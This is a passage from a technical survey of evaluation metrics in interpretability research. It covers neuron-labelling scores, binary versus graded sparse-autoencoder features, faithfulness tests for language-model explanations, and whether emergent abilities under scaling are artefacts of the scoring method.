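| Cosine similarity | the same, without subtracting the averages | graded | 99.5% | 99.3% |
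| AUPRC | precision across all levels of recall | on/off | 95.6% | 99.5% |
| F1 | harmonic mean of precision and recall | on/off | 93.7% | 99.8% |
| IoU | overlap divided by union | on/off | 93.6% | 99.8% |
| Recall | share of active inputs with the concept | on/off | 98.7% | 0.0% |
| Accuracy | share of inputs where neuron and label agree | on/off | 23.8% | 70.4% |
| AUC | how well the label separates active from inactive inputs | on/off | 95.0% | 59.2% |
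| Inverse AUC | how well the activation separates inputs with and without the concept | graded | 52.8% | 100.0% |
| Mean activation difference | average activation with the concept minus the average without | graded | 59.8% | 99.3% |
| Spearman correlation | correlation between ranks | graded, as ranks | 64.1% | 49.2% |

Binarizing activations doesn't determine whether a metric is reliable. Three of the five metrics that passed use on/off activations, and three of the six failed metrics in the table use graded ones.

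Most failures instead come from rare concepts. Suppose a concept appears in one input in 1,000, and a neuron's activation is 1 when the concept is present and 0 otherwise. Deleting half the labels lowers the IoU from 1 to 0.5, however rare the concept is, because IoU ignores inputs that are inactive and unlabelled. Accuracy counts those inputs, so it falls only from 1 to 0.9995. The mean activation difference also barely changes, because the average activation stays at 1 on the inputs that are still labelled and rises only from 0 to 0.0005 on the unlabelled inputs, most of which are inactive.

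A good metric can still fail if the cutoff is bad. The percentages above are averages over eight sets of neurons from image and language models. In one set, the output neurons of a model trained to recognise places, deleting labels lowered F1 and IoU for only 57% of neurons, probably because the cutoff was too strict. If a concept appears in 100 images and the neuron counts as active on only five of them, the IoU is 0.05. Deleting half the labels leaves about 2.5 matches out of 52.5 images, or 0.048, a drop so small that the score can easily rise by chance. Only correlation and cosine similarity exceeded 90% in both tests on all eight sets, and neither needs a cutoff for activations.

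Oikarinen and colleagues also tested the metrics on neurons whose function they already knew, such as a classifier's output neurons. They scored every pairing of neuron and description and measured how well each metric ranked the correct pairs above the incorrect ones, where 1 is perfect and random guessing scores near 0. Correlation scored 0.88, cosine similarity 0.87, AUPRC 0.84, and F1 and IoU both 0.81. Oikarinen and colleagues suggest that graded metrics do somewhat better because a cutoff discards information and no single cutoff suits every neuron. That pattern holds among the metrics that passed the first tests, but not among the others. Precision, which uses on/off activations, scored 0.80, while the graded mean activation difference scored 0.70 and Spearman correlation 0.09.

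Cosine similarity is sensitive to a neuron's baseline activation, a weakness that these averages don't show. On one set of neurons, adding 1 to every activation cut the cosine similarity score from 0.90 to 0.04, because a neuron that is always somewhat active resembles a concept that is almost always present. The correlation score did not change, because correlation subtracts the mean first.

A graded metric such as correlation can lose its advantage if the way inputs are sampled reintroduces a cutoff. Some studies of language models compute correlation on a sample in which half the inputs come from those that activate the neuron most strongly and half are random. With this sampling, correlation fell for only 60% of neurons in the extra-labels test, compared with 99.9% on uniformly sampled inputs. The random half is too small to contain many examples of a rare concept, so a description that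 is too broad goes unnoticed. Reweighting the inputs to correct for the oversampling of strong activations would avoid this.

Some metrics also need far more data than others. For the simulation by Yan and colleagues, with 10,000 inputs and a concept present in 0.1% of them, their formulas give a 95% error bound of 0.014 for accuracy, 0.06 for IoU and 0.43 for AUC. Accuracy is the easiest to estimate because every input counts equally, but this also makes it uninformative about rare concepts. The bound for IoU is more than three times the true IoU of 0.018, so even 10,000 inputs may be too few to compare two rare concepts.

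### Meaning in the strength of a feature

Many neurons respond to several unrelated things, so no description fits them well. Researchers therefore often use sparse autoencoders (SAEs), small networks that rewrite a hidden state as a combination of a few "features" from a much larger set. *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces* (2026) gives the standard form:

z = σ(W_enc h + b_enc)

ĥ = W_dec z + b_dec

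Here h is the hidden state, z lists the feature activations and ĥ is the reconstruction. The function σ makes most activations zero and the rest positive. Each active feature adds its vector, multiplied by its activation, to the reconstruction. Training makes ĥ as close to h as possible.

Whether a feature is on depends partly on the activation function σ. A TopK autoencoder keeps the k largest activations at each token and sets the others to zero, so a feature with a value of 3 can be on at one token and off at another where at least k others have higher values. A JumpReLU autoencoder learns a separate threshold for each feature. Researchers may add another cutoff later. *Binary Sparse Coding for Interpretability* (Quirke, Shabalin and Belrose, 2025) describes a text classifier that adds up each feature's activations over a passage and counts the feature as present or absent using a fixed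 threshold of 1.

A feature that is on can have any positive strength, and the strength may carry meaning that a label misses. Quirke and colleagues found a feature in the language model SmolLM2-135M that mostly marks special characters in Python documentation when its activation is in the top 70% of its range, but is active in a wide variety of other contexts at lower levels. A researcher who looked only at the strongest examples would call it a code feature. Later layers could respond differently to strong and weak activations, so the feature could represent several things at once.

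Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025) conclude in *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* that showing a feature is active exactly when a concept is present doesn't fully explain the feature. In their view, the researcher must also explain how strongly the feature activates, or claim that the strength doesn't matter.

### Forcing features to be binary

Quirke and colleagues tried to remove the problem by training features that can only be 0 or 1. They modified a TopK autoencoder to replace every positive activation with 1. This step function has no useful slope for training, so they used the slope of a smooth curve instead. Most of their experiments used a variant that predicts a feed-forward layer's output from its input, and they trained graded and binary versions of it.

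A language model wrote a description of each feature after seeing 40 examples of text on which the feature was active, drawn from across its range of strengths. The model then used the description to classify 50 new examples on which the feature was active and 50 random ones on which it was not. The feature's interpretability score is the F1 of these answers. The score measures only whether the description predicts when the feature is on. This is enough for a binary feature, but it doesn't test whether the description predicts how strongly a graded feature is active.

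On SmolLM2-135M, binary features scored at least as well as graded ones at every layer tested. But when Quirke and colleagues weighted each feature by how often it was active, the binary features often scored lower. The binary version had more features that were active extremely often. One was active on over half of all tokens and had no clear meaning, while no graded feature was active on more than 10% of tokens.

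Weighting features by how often they are active can reverse a comparison between binary and graded features. Suppose 99 binary features are each active on 1% of tokens and score 0.9, while another is active on 50% and scores 0.5. Their unweighted average is 0.90, but their weighted average is 0.77 because the last feature accounts for a third of all activations. Graded features that all scored 0.8 would therefore rank below the binary features on the unweighted average but above them on the weighted average.

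The unweighted average suits someone who wants to understand a feature picked from the list, while the weighted average is better for explaining what is active at a given token. Another of their experiments supports using the weighted average to estimate how much of the model's behaviour the descriptions cover. They sorted binary features by score into groups with about the same total number of activations and switched off one group at a time. Nearly all the groups had a similar effect on the model's predictions, although two groups with very high scores had a larger effect. This suggests that across most of the score range, an activation of a poorly understood feature matters about as much as an activation of a well-understood one.

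Replacing the original layer with the binary version also raised the model's next-token loss more than using graded features did. Quirke and colleagues suggest that training moved the information once held in weak activations into the very frequent features. If so, binarization moves the part that is hard to interpret instead of removing it. They do not recommend binary features for most purposes.

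The higher loss is good evidence that activation strength carried information that the binary features failed to replace. The evidence for where that information went is weaker, because the frequent features could also be a side effect of training. Training was less stable for binary features, and with one common optimiser, nearly all the features in the binary autoencoders collapsed. A direct test would check whether the frequent binary features predict the weak activations of the graded ones.

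The weighted result also did not hold in a larger model, SmolLM2-1.7B, where binary features scored higher on both averages. For judging individual tokens, their unweighted average was 0.88 against 0.78, and their weighted average was 0.80 against 0.66. Quirke and colleagues trained only one pair for this model, so chance could explain the difference from the smaller model.

All these scores are probably too high, because half of the test examples are random text on which the feature is inactive. Suppose a feature is active on 0.1% of passages, and its description fits all of those plus an equal number of inactive ones. On all passages, F1 would be 0.67. In a test with 50 active passages and 50 random inactive ones, the description would wrongly fit only about 0.05 passages on average, so the measured F1 would be 0.9995. Quirke and colleagues found a real example, a binary feature that had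 a perfect score with the description "the verb 'search' or its variants" but was inactive on several uses of those words in the text they inspected. F1 passed the extra-labels test above, but only on data where the concept was as common as it really is.

### How much does binarization lose?

Cho, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Binary Autoencoder for Mechanistic Interpretability of Large Language Models*, came to a more favourable conclusion. Their autoencoder also uses activations of 0 or 1, but instead of keeping the k largest, it penalises the entropy of the activations across each batch of examples. This discourages features that are on very often, as well as features that tend to switch on together. They measured reconstruction loss, the distance between the original hidden state and the reconstructed one, in two Llama models:

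| Model and layer | ReLU autoencoder (graded) | TopK autoencoder (graded) | Binary autoencoder |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1B, layer 5 | 0.003 | 0.002 | 0.004 |
| 1B, layer 9 | 0.0002 | 0.004 | 0.006 |
| 1B, layer 11 | 0.01 | 0.008 | 0.01 |
| 1B, layer 14 | 0.00003 | 0.03 | 0.04 |
| 3B, layer 20 | 0.006 | 0.05 | 0.07 |

Cho and colleagues see no significant difference between the binary autoencoder and the others. Its loss is fairly close to the TopK autoencoder's, though 25% to 100% higher in every row. It is about 30 times as high as the ReLU autoencoder's at layer 9 and over 1,000 times as high at layer 14. The ReLU comparison may not be fair, since a ReLU autoencoder has no fixed limit on how many features are active, but it doesn't support the claim of little extra loss.

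This result is consistent with the rise in prediction loss that Quirke and colleagues found, because reconstruction loss and prediction loss measure different things. Some directions in the hidden state barely affect the logits directly, as in the case of the entropy neurons discussed earlier. A small reconstruction error could therefore raise prediction loss a lot in one direction and almost not at all in another.

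Cho and colleagues learned more about strength from a second experiment, in which they combined several binary activations into one graded value before reconstructing the hidden state. One bit allows a feature two levels, two bits allow four, and four bits allow sixteen. The number of feature vectors used for reconstruction stayed the same. At layer 11, the loss fell from 0.0110 with one bit to 0.0077 with two and 0.0066 with four, a total reduction of 40%, most of which came with the second bit. Some of the improvement could come from the encoder, which also grew with the number of bits, but the simplest explanation is that a few levels of strength recover much of the information that binarization loses.

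The number of features in regular use fell from 5,464 to 2,841 over the same range. Cho and colleagues suggest that a binary autoencoder has to split a continuous attribute, such as a colour value, into several features, which extra levels can merge again. If so, the two studies would show different effects of restricting features to on or off. Quirke and colleagues fixed the number of active features, and some features became active very often. Cho and colleagues' entropy penalty discourages such frequent features, and their autoencoder used a larger number of features instead. The studies differ in too many other ways to confirm this explanation.

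In four of the five layers, the binary autoencoder had more features with a non-zero interpretability score than the TopK autoencoder, but its average score was lower in all five. Counting features with a non-zero score is a threshold measure, and it favours the design that produces more features.

### Replacing circuit nodes with step functions

Both autoencoder studies tested whether binary features can reconstruct activations, while Gao and colleagues tested whether a model can still do a task without its activation strengths. They trained small models on Python code and forced most of the weights to be zero, which gives each neuron only a few connections and makes circuits easier to trace. They looked for the smallest circuit that could do each of 20 tasks, such as choosing whether to end a string with a single or double quotation mark.

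They replaced the activation x of each node in a circuit with a step function, where ℓ and r are the node's low and high values:

ψ(x) = ℓ if x < (ℓ + r)/2, otherwise r

To choose ℓ and r, they tried cutoffs at a quarter, half and three quarters of the way through the node's range and averaged the activations on each side. They then gradually turned each node from graded to binary and measured how much the task loss increased. The circuits still worked on many tasks, which shows that two levels per node can be enough. The results were noisy, but the loss tended to increase less in larger models with the same number of non-zero weights. Allowing more non-zero weights also tended to help, even though it made the circuits larger, so a small circuit does not necessarily have on/off nodes.

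Two levels can be enough when only the sign of a neuron's value matters, as in the quotation-mark circuit. One neuron in the circuit detects an opening quotation mark. A second is positive for a double mark and negative for a single one, and an attention head copies the second neuron's value to the end of the string.

Other nodes take a range of values. Some have values that grow steadily through the text so that the model pays more attention to recent tokens. When the model must close a list with one bracket or two, one node's value represents how deeply the lists are nested. An attention head computes this value by averaging an "open bracket" signal over all the tokens so far, and a later head in effect applies a threshold to decide whether to write two brackets.

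Suppose the signal is 1 at each opening bracket and 0 elsewhere, and the threshold is 0.075. After 20 tokens, the average is 0.05 for a single list with one opening bracket and 0.10 for a nested list with two. After 40 tokens, the average for the nested list falls to 0.05, so the model closes only one bracket. Gao and colleagues predicted this error from the circuit and confirmed that longer lists caused it in the full model by weakening the node's activation. The same error occurred in ordinary models of similar ability. They could also make the model write two closing brackets after a single list by putting an unmatched bracket in a comment before it. Someone who described the node as "on inside a list" could not have predicted either error from that description.

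This is stronger evidence than a higher reconstruction loss that activation strength is meaningful, because it identifies what the strength represents and how the model uses it. It also shows that strength can be easy to interpret, whereas the weak activations that concerned Quirke and colleagues had no clear meaning.

A circuit that still works with step functions may have nodes whose strengths carry information. A cutoff between one and two open brackets would preserve the choice in this task, but it would erase the difference between being in a single list and being in no list. Gao and colleagues also fitted the low and high values to each task, so the test shows that a binary version can work, but the original model may still have used the strengths. Causal scrubbing, the method from the previous section, is a stricter test. If "on" fully explains a node, exchanging one "on" value for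 any other should not harm performance. Gao and colleagues' models passed this test on some tasks but not on others.

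## Testing whether a model's stated reasons match its choices

A language model can explain its answers, but a plausible explanation may leave out what determined the answer. Researchers call an explanation faithful if it reports the factors that influenced the model. They usually can't observe those factors directly, so they change the input, see whether the answer changes, and check whether the explanation mentions what they changed. The results depend on whether they count how often the model's answer changes or measure how much the probabilities of its answers shift.

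### The counterfactual test

Atanasova, Camburu and colleagues (2023), in *Faithfulness Tests for Natural Language Explanations*, introduced the counterfactual test, which has three steps:

1. Insert a word or short phrase into the question.
2. Check whether the model's answer changes.
3. If it does, check whether the new explanation mentions the inserted text. If it doesn't, count the explanation as unfaithful.

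In one example, a model had to decide whether a description of a man in a black suit entails the statement "A tall person in a suit", contradicts it, or does neither. The model answered "neutral". When the researchers changed "a suit" to "a blue suit" in the statement, the answer became "contradiction", but the explanation was "A man is not a tall person". This explanation fails the test because it doesn't mention the colour.

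Atanasova and colleagues inserted either random adjectives and adverbs or text from an editor they had trained to change the answer. For one model on e-SNLI, a dataset of sentence pairs, random words changed the answer to 38.9% of questions, and the explanation omitted the inserted word in 60.4% of those cases. The editor changed 56.7% of answers, with omissions in 46.1% of those cases. Unfaithful explanations were therefore more common with random words as a share of changed answers, but more common with the editor as a share of all questions (26.2% against 23.5%). The share of all questions also rises if researchers try more insertions per question, and Atanasova and colleagues warn that it is not an overall estimate of unfaithfulness.

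### Correlating mentions with probability shifts

The earlier example of a word that moves a probability from 49% to 51% comes from Siegel and colleagues' criticism of this test. They also pointed out that an explanation can easily pass the test by repeating the whole question. Such an explanation always mentions the inserted word, but it gives no information about which words mattered.

Two of their examples with Llama 2 70B show how arbitrary the cutoff can be. When they asked where a "halal business restaurant" is likely to be, instead of a "business restaurant", the probability of the answer "business sector" fell from 84.6% to 41.9%, but it remained the top choice. The total variation was 0.43. In another task, the model had to pick the sentence that violates common sense. Changing "cars are a useful mode of transportation" to "Grey cars are…" raised the probability of picking that sentence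 from 8.6% to 50.3%, which changed the answer. The total variation was 0.42, almost the same as in the first example, but the flip test checks the explanation only in the second.

Their replacement, the correlational counterfactual test (CCT), uses every insertion. It measures the correlation between the total variation an insertion causes and whether the explanation mentions it:

CCT = (mean TV if mentioned − mean TV if not mentioned) / SD(TV) × √(s(1 − s))

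Here TV is the total variation between the model's answer probabilities before and after the insertion, SD is the standard deviation of TV, and s is the share of insertions that the explanations mention. The score is high if explanations mention the words that matter and omit the ones that don't. Mentioning words at random gives a score of about zero. If the explanations repeat every question in full, there are no unmentioned words to compare, so the score is undefined.

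### A reversal and its cause

Siegel and colleagues applied both tests to three sizes of Llama 2, inserting random adjectives and adverbs and using another model to discard the least natural insertions. These are the results for the 70-billion-parameter model when it answered before explaining. The last column uses a rank correlation instead of the ordinary correlation.

| Dataset | Task | Unfaithful by flip test | CCT | CCT using ranks |
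|---|---|---|---|---|
| e-SNLI | relate two sentences | 29.3% | 0.411 | 0.329 |
| ECQA | answer a common-sense question with five options | 24.1% | 0.083 | 0.068 |
| ComVE | pick the sentence that violates common sense | 70.0% | 0.172 | 0.046 |

Explanations on ECQA look the most faithful by the flip test and the least faithful by the CCT. ECQA and e-SNLI reverse order between the two tests at all three model sizes, whether the model explains before or after answering. The order of ECQA and ComVE is less certain because it changes when the correlation uses ranks.

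The example explanations in ECQA's prompts are long and go through every wrong option, and the model imitates them. Its explanations therefore mention most words, often including the ones that matter. When asked where to find "elaborate fish for sale", for example, it repeated "elaborate" in five sentences, although inserting the word had barely changed any probability.

However, the CCT differs from the flip test in two ways. It uses a graded measure of impact instead of flips, and it penalises explanations for mentioning words that have little effect on the model's choice. We can find out which difference causes the reversal by changing one at a time.

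Graded impact alone doesn't solve the problem, because it doesn't penalise harmless mentions. If we scored an explanation by the share of all total variation that came from words it mentioned, an explanation that repeated the whole question would still score 100%.

Now suppose we keep the flips but correlate them with mentions. In this invented example, two models each face 1,000 insertions, 100 of which flip the answer:

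| Explanations | Mentioned after 100 flips | Mentioned after 900 non-flips | Unfaithful by flip test | Correlation of flips and mentions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Long | 76 | 630 | 24% | 0.04 |
| Short | 70 | 270 | 30% | 0.25 |

As on ECQA, the long explanations score better on the flip test and worse on the correlation. Neither measure uses probabilities, so penalising harmless mentions is enough to reverse the ranking.

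Siegel, Heess and colleagues (2025), in *Verbosity Tradeoffs and the Impact of Scale*, tested this correlation between flips and mentions, which they call the phi-CCT, on 75 models. They used the same three datasets, with 20,000 insertions for each dataset and up to 20 prompt variations per model. Across these settings, the phi-CCT explained 92% of the variance in the original CCT, while the flip test explained 9%. They conclude that token probabilities make little difference to overall scores and recommend replacing the original CCT with the phi-CCT.

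The two correlations are probably so close because most random insertions barely change the probabilities, and those that change them a lot usually flip the answer. If every insertion either changed nothing or moved all the probability to a new answer, the two scores would be identical. Shifts like the one caused by "halal" are too rare to affect the average much.

This is strong evidence that the penalty for harmless mentions, rather than the use of probabilities, causes most of the difference between the flip test and the CCT. The evidence about the original reversal is indirect, because Llama 2 was not among the 75 models. An R² of 0.92 doesn't rule out that the cutoff weakens correlations, as cutoffs usually do, because the phi-CCT would still predict the CCT perfectly if using flips lowered every correlation by a fifth.

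### How rare flips and long explanations affect the score

The correlation has a weakness of its own, which Siegel and colleagues derived in the follow-up. Let h be the share of answer-changing words that the explanations mention, f the share of other words they mention, and k the ratio of flips to non-flips. Then:

phi-CCT = √k (h − f) / √[(hk + f)((1 − h)k + 1 − f)]

For the short explanations above, h is 0.7 and f is 0.3. With these values, the score is 0.40 if half the insertions flip the answer, 0.25 if 10% do, and 0.10 if 1.4% do, which is the rate reported for Qwen 2.5 72B on ComVE. The explanations are equally informative in each case, so low scores on a dataset can partly reflect how rarely the inserted words change the answer. The original CCT has the same problem.

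Rare flips alone are unlikely to explain the gap between e-SNLI and ECQA. In the 2024 results, explanations on e-SNLI mentioned high-impact words clearly more often than low-impact ones, while explanations on ECQA mentioned words at nearly the same rate regardless of their impact.

When flips are rare, most insertions are harmless, so a correlation falls more when explanations mention too many insertions than when they mention too few. Asking Qwen 2.5 72B for concise explanations therefore gave higher scores than asking for comprehensive ones. To reduce this effect, Siegel and colleagues asked each model for explanations at five levels of detail and plotted h against f for each. Their score, F-AUROC, is the area under the outer boundary of these points. It is 0.5 for uninformative explanations and 1 for perfect ones, and it doesn't depend on how common flips are. It also tended to rise with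 model size within each family. Like the phi-CCT, F-AUROC uses only flips, so both measures the group now recommends ignore probabilities, as did the flip test it had criticised for this.

Tests of reasoning models often still don't penalize a model for mentioning information that didn't affect its answer. Researchers add a hint such as "A Stanford professor thinks the answer is B" and check whether the model's written reasoning acknowledges it. *Lie to Me* (2026) and *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (2025) score only the responses in which the model switched to the hinted answer. A model that mentioned every hint, including those it ignored, would therefore get a perfect score.

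A different denominator causes another problem in *Counterfactual Tests for Measuring Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness in Visual Language Models* (2026). This study removed an object from each image and tested eight models that answer questions about images. Its flip score is one minus a fraction, which is the number of examples where the answer changed but the explanation did not mention the object, divided by the total number of examples. The table gives averages over the eight models.

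| Dataset | Measure | Answer, then explain | Explain, then answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| A-OKVQA | Flip score | 0.951 | 0.930 |
| A-OKVQA | Correlation | 0.303 | 0.200 |
| SNLI-VE | Flip score | 0.949 | 0.895 |
| SNLI-VE | Correlation | 0.264 | 0.129 |

Answering first scores better on both measures, for every model and both datasets, but the flip scores are all close to 1. An example can fail only if the answer flips, which is uncommon. In a sample of 500 SNLI-VE images, removing the object changed 9.4% of Qwen3.5-9B's answers when it answered first, so explanations that never mentioned the object would still have scored 0.906.

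Explaining first raised the flip rate in that sample to 13.8%. If the sample's flip rates held for the full dataset, the model's flip score of 0.960 when it answered first would mean that it omitted the object after about 43% of flips, and its score of 0.919 when it explained first would mean that it did so after about 59%.

The correlations may exaggerate the advantage of answering first. In a control, the image editor reproduced images without removing anything. When the model explained first, this alone caused an average total variation of 0.079, compared with 0.138 when the object was removed. When the model answered first, the figures were 0.035 and 0.096. Explaining first therefore adds more variation unrelated to the object, which would lower the correlation even if the explanations were equally faithful.

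### Do graded tests identify faithful explanations better?

All these comparisons lack a known right answer. In *A Causal Lens for Evaluating Faithfulness Metrics*, Zaman and Srivastava (2025) tried to create one by changing a model's beliefs. For example, they made one copy of a model treat Rihanna as a researcher and another treat her as a lawyer. Both copies should answer that she is not a singer, but for different reasons, so an explanation that is faithful for one is unfaithful for the other. The researchers scored each faithfulness test by how often it gave the faithful explanation a strictly higher score than the unfaithful one.

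They compared yes-or-no and graded versions of four tests that alter a model's written reasoning and measure the effect on its answer. The graded version scored higher in all 16 combinations of test and task. When they replaced the reasoning with dots on the fact-checking task, for example, the yes-or-no version scored 0.008 and the graded one 0.824.

This comparison is unfair to the yes-or-no versions. They can give only two scores, so the two explanations often tie, and a tie counts as a failure. Breaking ties at random would raise a score of b to at most (1 + b)/2, or 0.504 in this example. The graded versions beat that upper limit in 7 of the 16 combinations. In the other nine, the published scores aren't enough to determine which version is better. Five of the graded scores were below 0.5, the score expected from guessing.

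Neither version can fix a poor definition of a faithful explanation. Checking whether an explanation contains the inserted word misses synonyms and would accept an explanation that calls the word irrelevant. Inserting a reason may also have little effect when the question already contains another sufficient reason, even if the model uses both. Parcalabescu and Frank (2023), in *On Measuring Faithfulness or Self-consistency of Natural Language Explanations*, argue more generally that such tests measure only whether a model's outputs are consistent with each other, because they ignore its internal workings. Siegel and colleagues reply that if an insertion changes the output probabilities, the model's reasoning depends on the inserted word, and an explanation can report or omit that dependence.

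### When flips and probabilities point in opposite directions

In *Does a model's stated reason for rejecting a candidate do any work?*, Rastogi (2026) tested the reasons a model gives for rejecting an option. The model reads short profiles of several candidates and chooses one, then names a candidate it rejected and says what is missing from that candidate's profile. The experimenter adds the missing information and asks the original question again.

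In one example, the question was which of two films had the director who died later. Llama-3.1-8B rejected another film on the list, *The Hole in the Wall*, because its profile did not mention the director's death. Rastogi then compared five conditions:

| Added sentence | In the rejected option's profile | In the profile of an option the model had not mentioned |
|---|---|---|
| The missing fact | R1 | R3 |
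| An irrelevant sentence of similar length | R2 | R4 |
| Nothing | R0 | R0 |

The added fact need not be true, because the model's stated reason was only that the profile omitted it. In R1, adding a sentence giving 2010 as the director's year of death made the model switch to *The Hole in the Wall*. In the other conditions, the model kept its original choice.

Rastogi also forced the model to answer with a single letter and recorded the probability of each option. The probability of *The Hole in the Wall* was 0.055 in R0, 0.079 in R1 and 0.089 in R2. Only the relevant sentence affected the written choice, but the irrelevant sentence raised the probability slightly more than the relevant one did.

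The full experiment had three parts. Part A used three models and four options, Part B used three other models, and Part C used Part A's models with six options. In each cell below, the first number is the odds ratio for the written choice. It is the number of questions where the model switched to the edited option only in the first condition, divided by the number where it switched only in the second. The second number in each cell is the difference between the two conditions in how much the edited option's probability rose.

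| Comparison | Part A | Part B | Part C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Content: R1 against R2 | 3.57, +0.038 | 1.67, +0.033 | 2.13, +0.037 |
| Content: R3 against R4 | 2.83, +0.035 | 3.25, +0.053 | 4.40, +0.024 |
| Location: R1 against R3 | 1.89, −0.008 | 0.83, −0.002 | 2.04, −0.015 |
| Location: R2 against R4 | 2.11, −0.012 | 1.22, +0.018 | 4.00, −0.026 |

In all six content comparisons, both measures show a larger effect for the relevant sentence. After a correction for twelve comparisons, only two of the six effects on written choices are statistically significant. All six probability intervals exclude zero, but Rastogi did not correct them. Without the correction, five of the six intervals for written choices also exclude an odds ratio of one, so the graded measure's advantage is small.

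The relevant added sentences also read more naturally in context than the others. Among the third of questions where the two sentences were closest in fluency, Part A's odds ratio for R1 against R2 fell from 3.57 to 2.00 and was no longer significant. Fluency may therefore explain part of the content effect.

The measures disagree on location in four of six comparisons. In three of the four, the probability difference is too close to zero for its sign to be reliable. The exception is R2 against R4 in Part C. The irrelevant sentence changed the written choice on 36 questions only when it was in the rejected option's profile, and on 9 only when it was in the other profile. Yet it raised the edited option's probability by 0.026 less when it was in the rejected option's profile (95% interval 0.007 to 0.046).

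Rastogi tested three explanations for this disagreement and found no support for any:

- **A ceiling.** The rejected option starts with a higher probability, so it may have less room to rise. Dividing each change by the available room should then shrink the gap, but it grew from −0.026 to −0.082. The average starting probabilities were only 0.140 and 0.060, so most options were far from any ceiling.
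- **The wrong quantity.** A flip depends on an option's margin over its best competitor, so the margin might agree with the written choices. The difference in margins was −0.040, which agrees with the probabilities instead.
- **A few large shifts.** A small number of large shifts might determine the average while most questions move the other way. In fact, the difference was negative on 226 questions and positive on 181, the same direction as the average.

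The margin test doesn't rule out the simpler explanation that the rejected option often starts close to the top. Suppose the model gives its choice a probability of 0.50, the rejected option 0.45 and a third option 0.05. Moving 0.05 from the choice to the rejected option flips the choice. Moving 0.08 from each of the two leaders to the third option does not, although it raises the third option's probability by 0.16 and its margin by 0.24, compared with 0.05 and 0.10 for the rejected option. Flips can therefore be more common for one location even when the average gains in probability and margin are larger for the other.

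Rastogi checked this possibility on questions where the two options started with similar probabilities. When the probabilities were within a factor of three of each other, written choices still favoured the rejected option, by 8 questions to 1. When they were within a factor of 1.5, the count was 4 to 0, which is too few questions to be significant. Nearly all these questions came from Llama-3.1-8B, so small starting margins could still explain the other models' results.

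As with the CCT, this comparison changes two things at once. One measure uses a cutoff and a written answer, while the other uses graded probabilities and a forced letter, and first-token probabilities often disagree with written answers. Counting how often the most probable letter changes would separate the two effects. If the result agreed with the written choices, the cutoff would explain the disagreement between the measures. If it agreed with the probabilities, the disagreement would come from how the model was asked to answer.

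The measures also cover different questions. For one model, the forced-letter method gave complete probabilities in only 55.4% of cases with four options and 32.8% with six. For a reasoning model, it failed in all 425 cases because the model always begins with its reasoning rather than a letter. *Thought Branches* (2025) instead runs a reasoning model repeatedly to estimate how a hint shifts the distribution of its final answers. This gives a graded measure without relying on the first token, but with 100 runs, the standard error for one question can be as high as 5 percentage points.

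Written choices have their own source of error because a program has to extract the answer from the text. In 17.1% of the responses that Rastogi could check, an early version of the program returned the option that the model had just rejected. One response chose *Nootrukku Nooru* and then explained why it had ruled out *The Hole in the Wall*, which the program recorded as the choice. This error would have made six of the twelve comparisons significant after correction, instead of four. After the fix, the program agreed with an independent rule on all 10,038 responses checked.

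## Sudden jumps in accuracy during scaling and training

Researchers plot a single score across models of increasing size, or across the stages of one model's training. Some of these curves stay flat and then rise steeply. The rise could reflect a sudden change in the model, or the scoring method could make a gradual change look sudden. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) still describes the question as contested.

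*Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (Wei, Tay et al., 2022) defines an ability as emergent if larger models have it and smaller ones do not, so that nobody could predict it by extrapolating from the smaller models. One example is a test of three-digit addition and subtraction and two-digit multiplication. GPT-3's score stayed close to zero while training compute grew by several orders of magnitude, then rose sharply at 13 billion parameters. The score of LaMDA, another family of models, rose sharply at 68 billion.

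### How a smooth improvement can look like a jump

Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo (2023), in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?*, argued that many of these jumps come from the score. Their argument has four steps:

1. The average loss per token falls smoothly as the number of parameters N grows, for example as (N/c)^α, where c is positive and α is negative.
2. The probability of getting a token right, p = exp(−loss), therefore rises smoothly.
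3. Researchers then apply a score that is a non-linear or discontinuous function of these probabilities.
4. The score can therefore rise sharply even if nothing in the model changes suddenly.

Exact match scores an answer 1 if every token is right and 0 otherwise. If an answer has ten tokens and the model gets each one right independently with probability p, the expected score is p¹⁰. The expected number of wrong tokens is 10(1 − p), which is roughly the token edit distance, the number of tokens one would have to insert, delete or replace to correct the answer.

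| Accuracy per token | Exact match | Wrong tokens per answer | Chance of scoring zero on 100 questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 0.001 | 5.0 | 91% |
| 0.60 | 0.006 | 4.0 | 55% |
| 0.70 | 0.028 | 3.0 | 6% |
| 0.80 | 0.107 | 2.0 | under 0.1% |
| 0.90 | 0.349 | 1.0 | under 0.1% |
| 0.95 | 0.599 | 0.5 | under 0.1% |

Raising per-token accuracy from 0.80 to 0.95 raises exact match from 0.11 to 0.60. The increase from 0.50 to 0.80 is twice as large, but it raises exact match by only 0.11.

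Token errors are not independent, as Schaeffer and colleagues acknowledge, and this affects how steep the curve is. Suppose answers are ten tokens long, and a model gets every token right on half the questions and 60% of tokens right on the other half. Its average accuracy per token is 0.80, for which the formula predicts an exact match of 0.11, but its actual exact match is about 0.50. When errors are concentrated in some of the answers, exact match rises earlier and more gradually than the formula predicts.

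### A steep formula, a cutoff or too few questions

Three features of a test can make smooth progress look sudden, and each has a different remedy.

The first is non-linearity. Exact match applies a threshold to each answer, but its average over many answers follows p¹⁰, which is a smooth curve. The curve is steep on a linear axis but not on a logarithmic one, because log(p¹⁰) is 10 log p. If every tenfold increase in model size halved the loss per token, exact match would go from 0.001 to 0.03, 0.18, 0.42 and 0.65. Someone who knew the formula could predict the later values from the first two.

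Multiple-choice accuracy applies a cutoff to each question. The score is 1 if the right option is the top choice and 0 otherwise, so it jumps when the right option overtakes the strongest wrong one. Over many questions, the average rises sharply only if the questions switch at about the same time. Suppose the right option's lead, in logits, is normally distributed across questions, and its mean rises from −0.5 to 0.5. Accuracy then rises from 31% to 69% if the standard deviation is 1, and from almost 0% to almost 100% if it is 0.1. A cutoff alone therefore doesn't explain a jump on a test whose questions vary widely in difficulty.

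The last column of the table shows the effect of too few questions. A model with a per-token accuracy of 0.50 gets about one answer in 1,000 right, so it will probably score zero on a test of 100 questions, as will many better models. The curve therefore looks flat, even though exact match rises sixfold between the first two rows. Testing too few models can also make improvement look sudden. Schaeffer and colleagues tested GPT-3 models with 0.35, 1.3, 6.7 and 175 billion parameters, so any improvement over the 26-fold gap between the last two appears as a single step.

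### The evidence for a mirage

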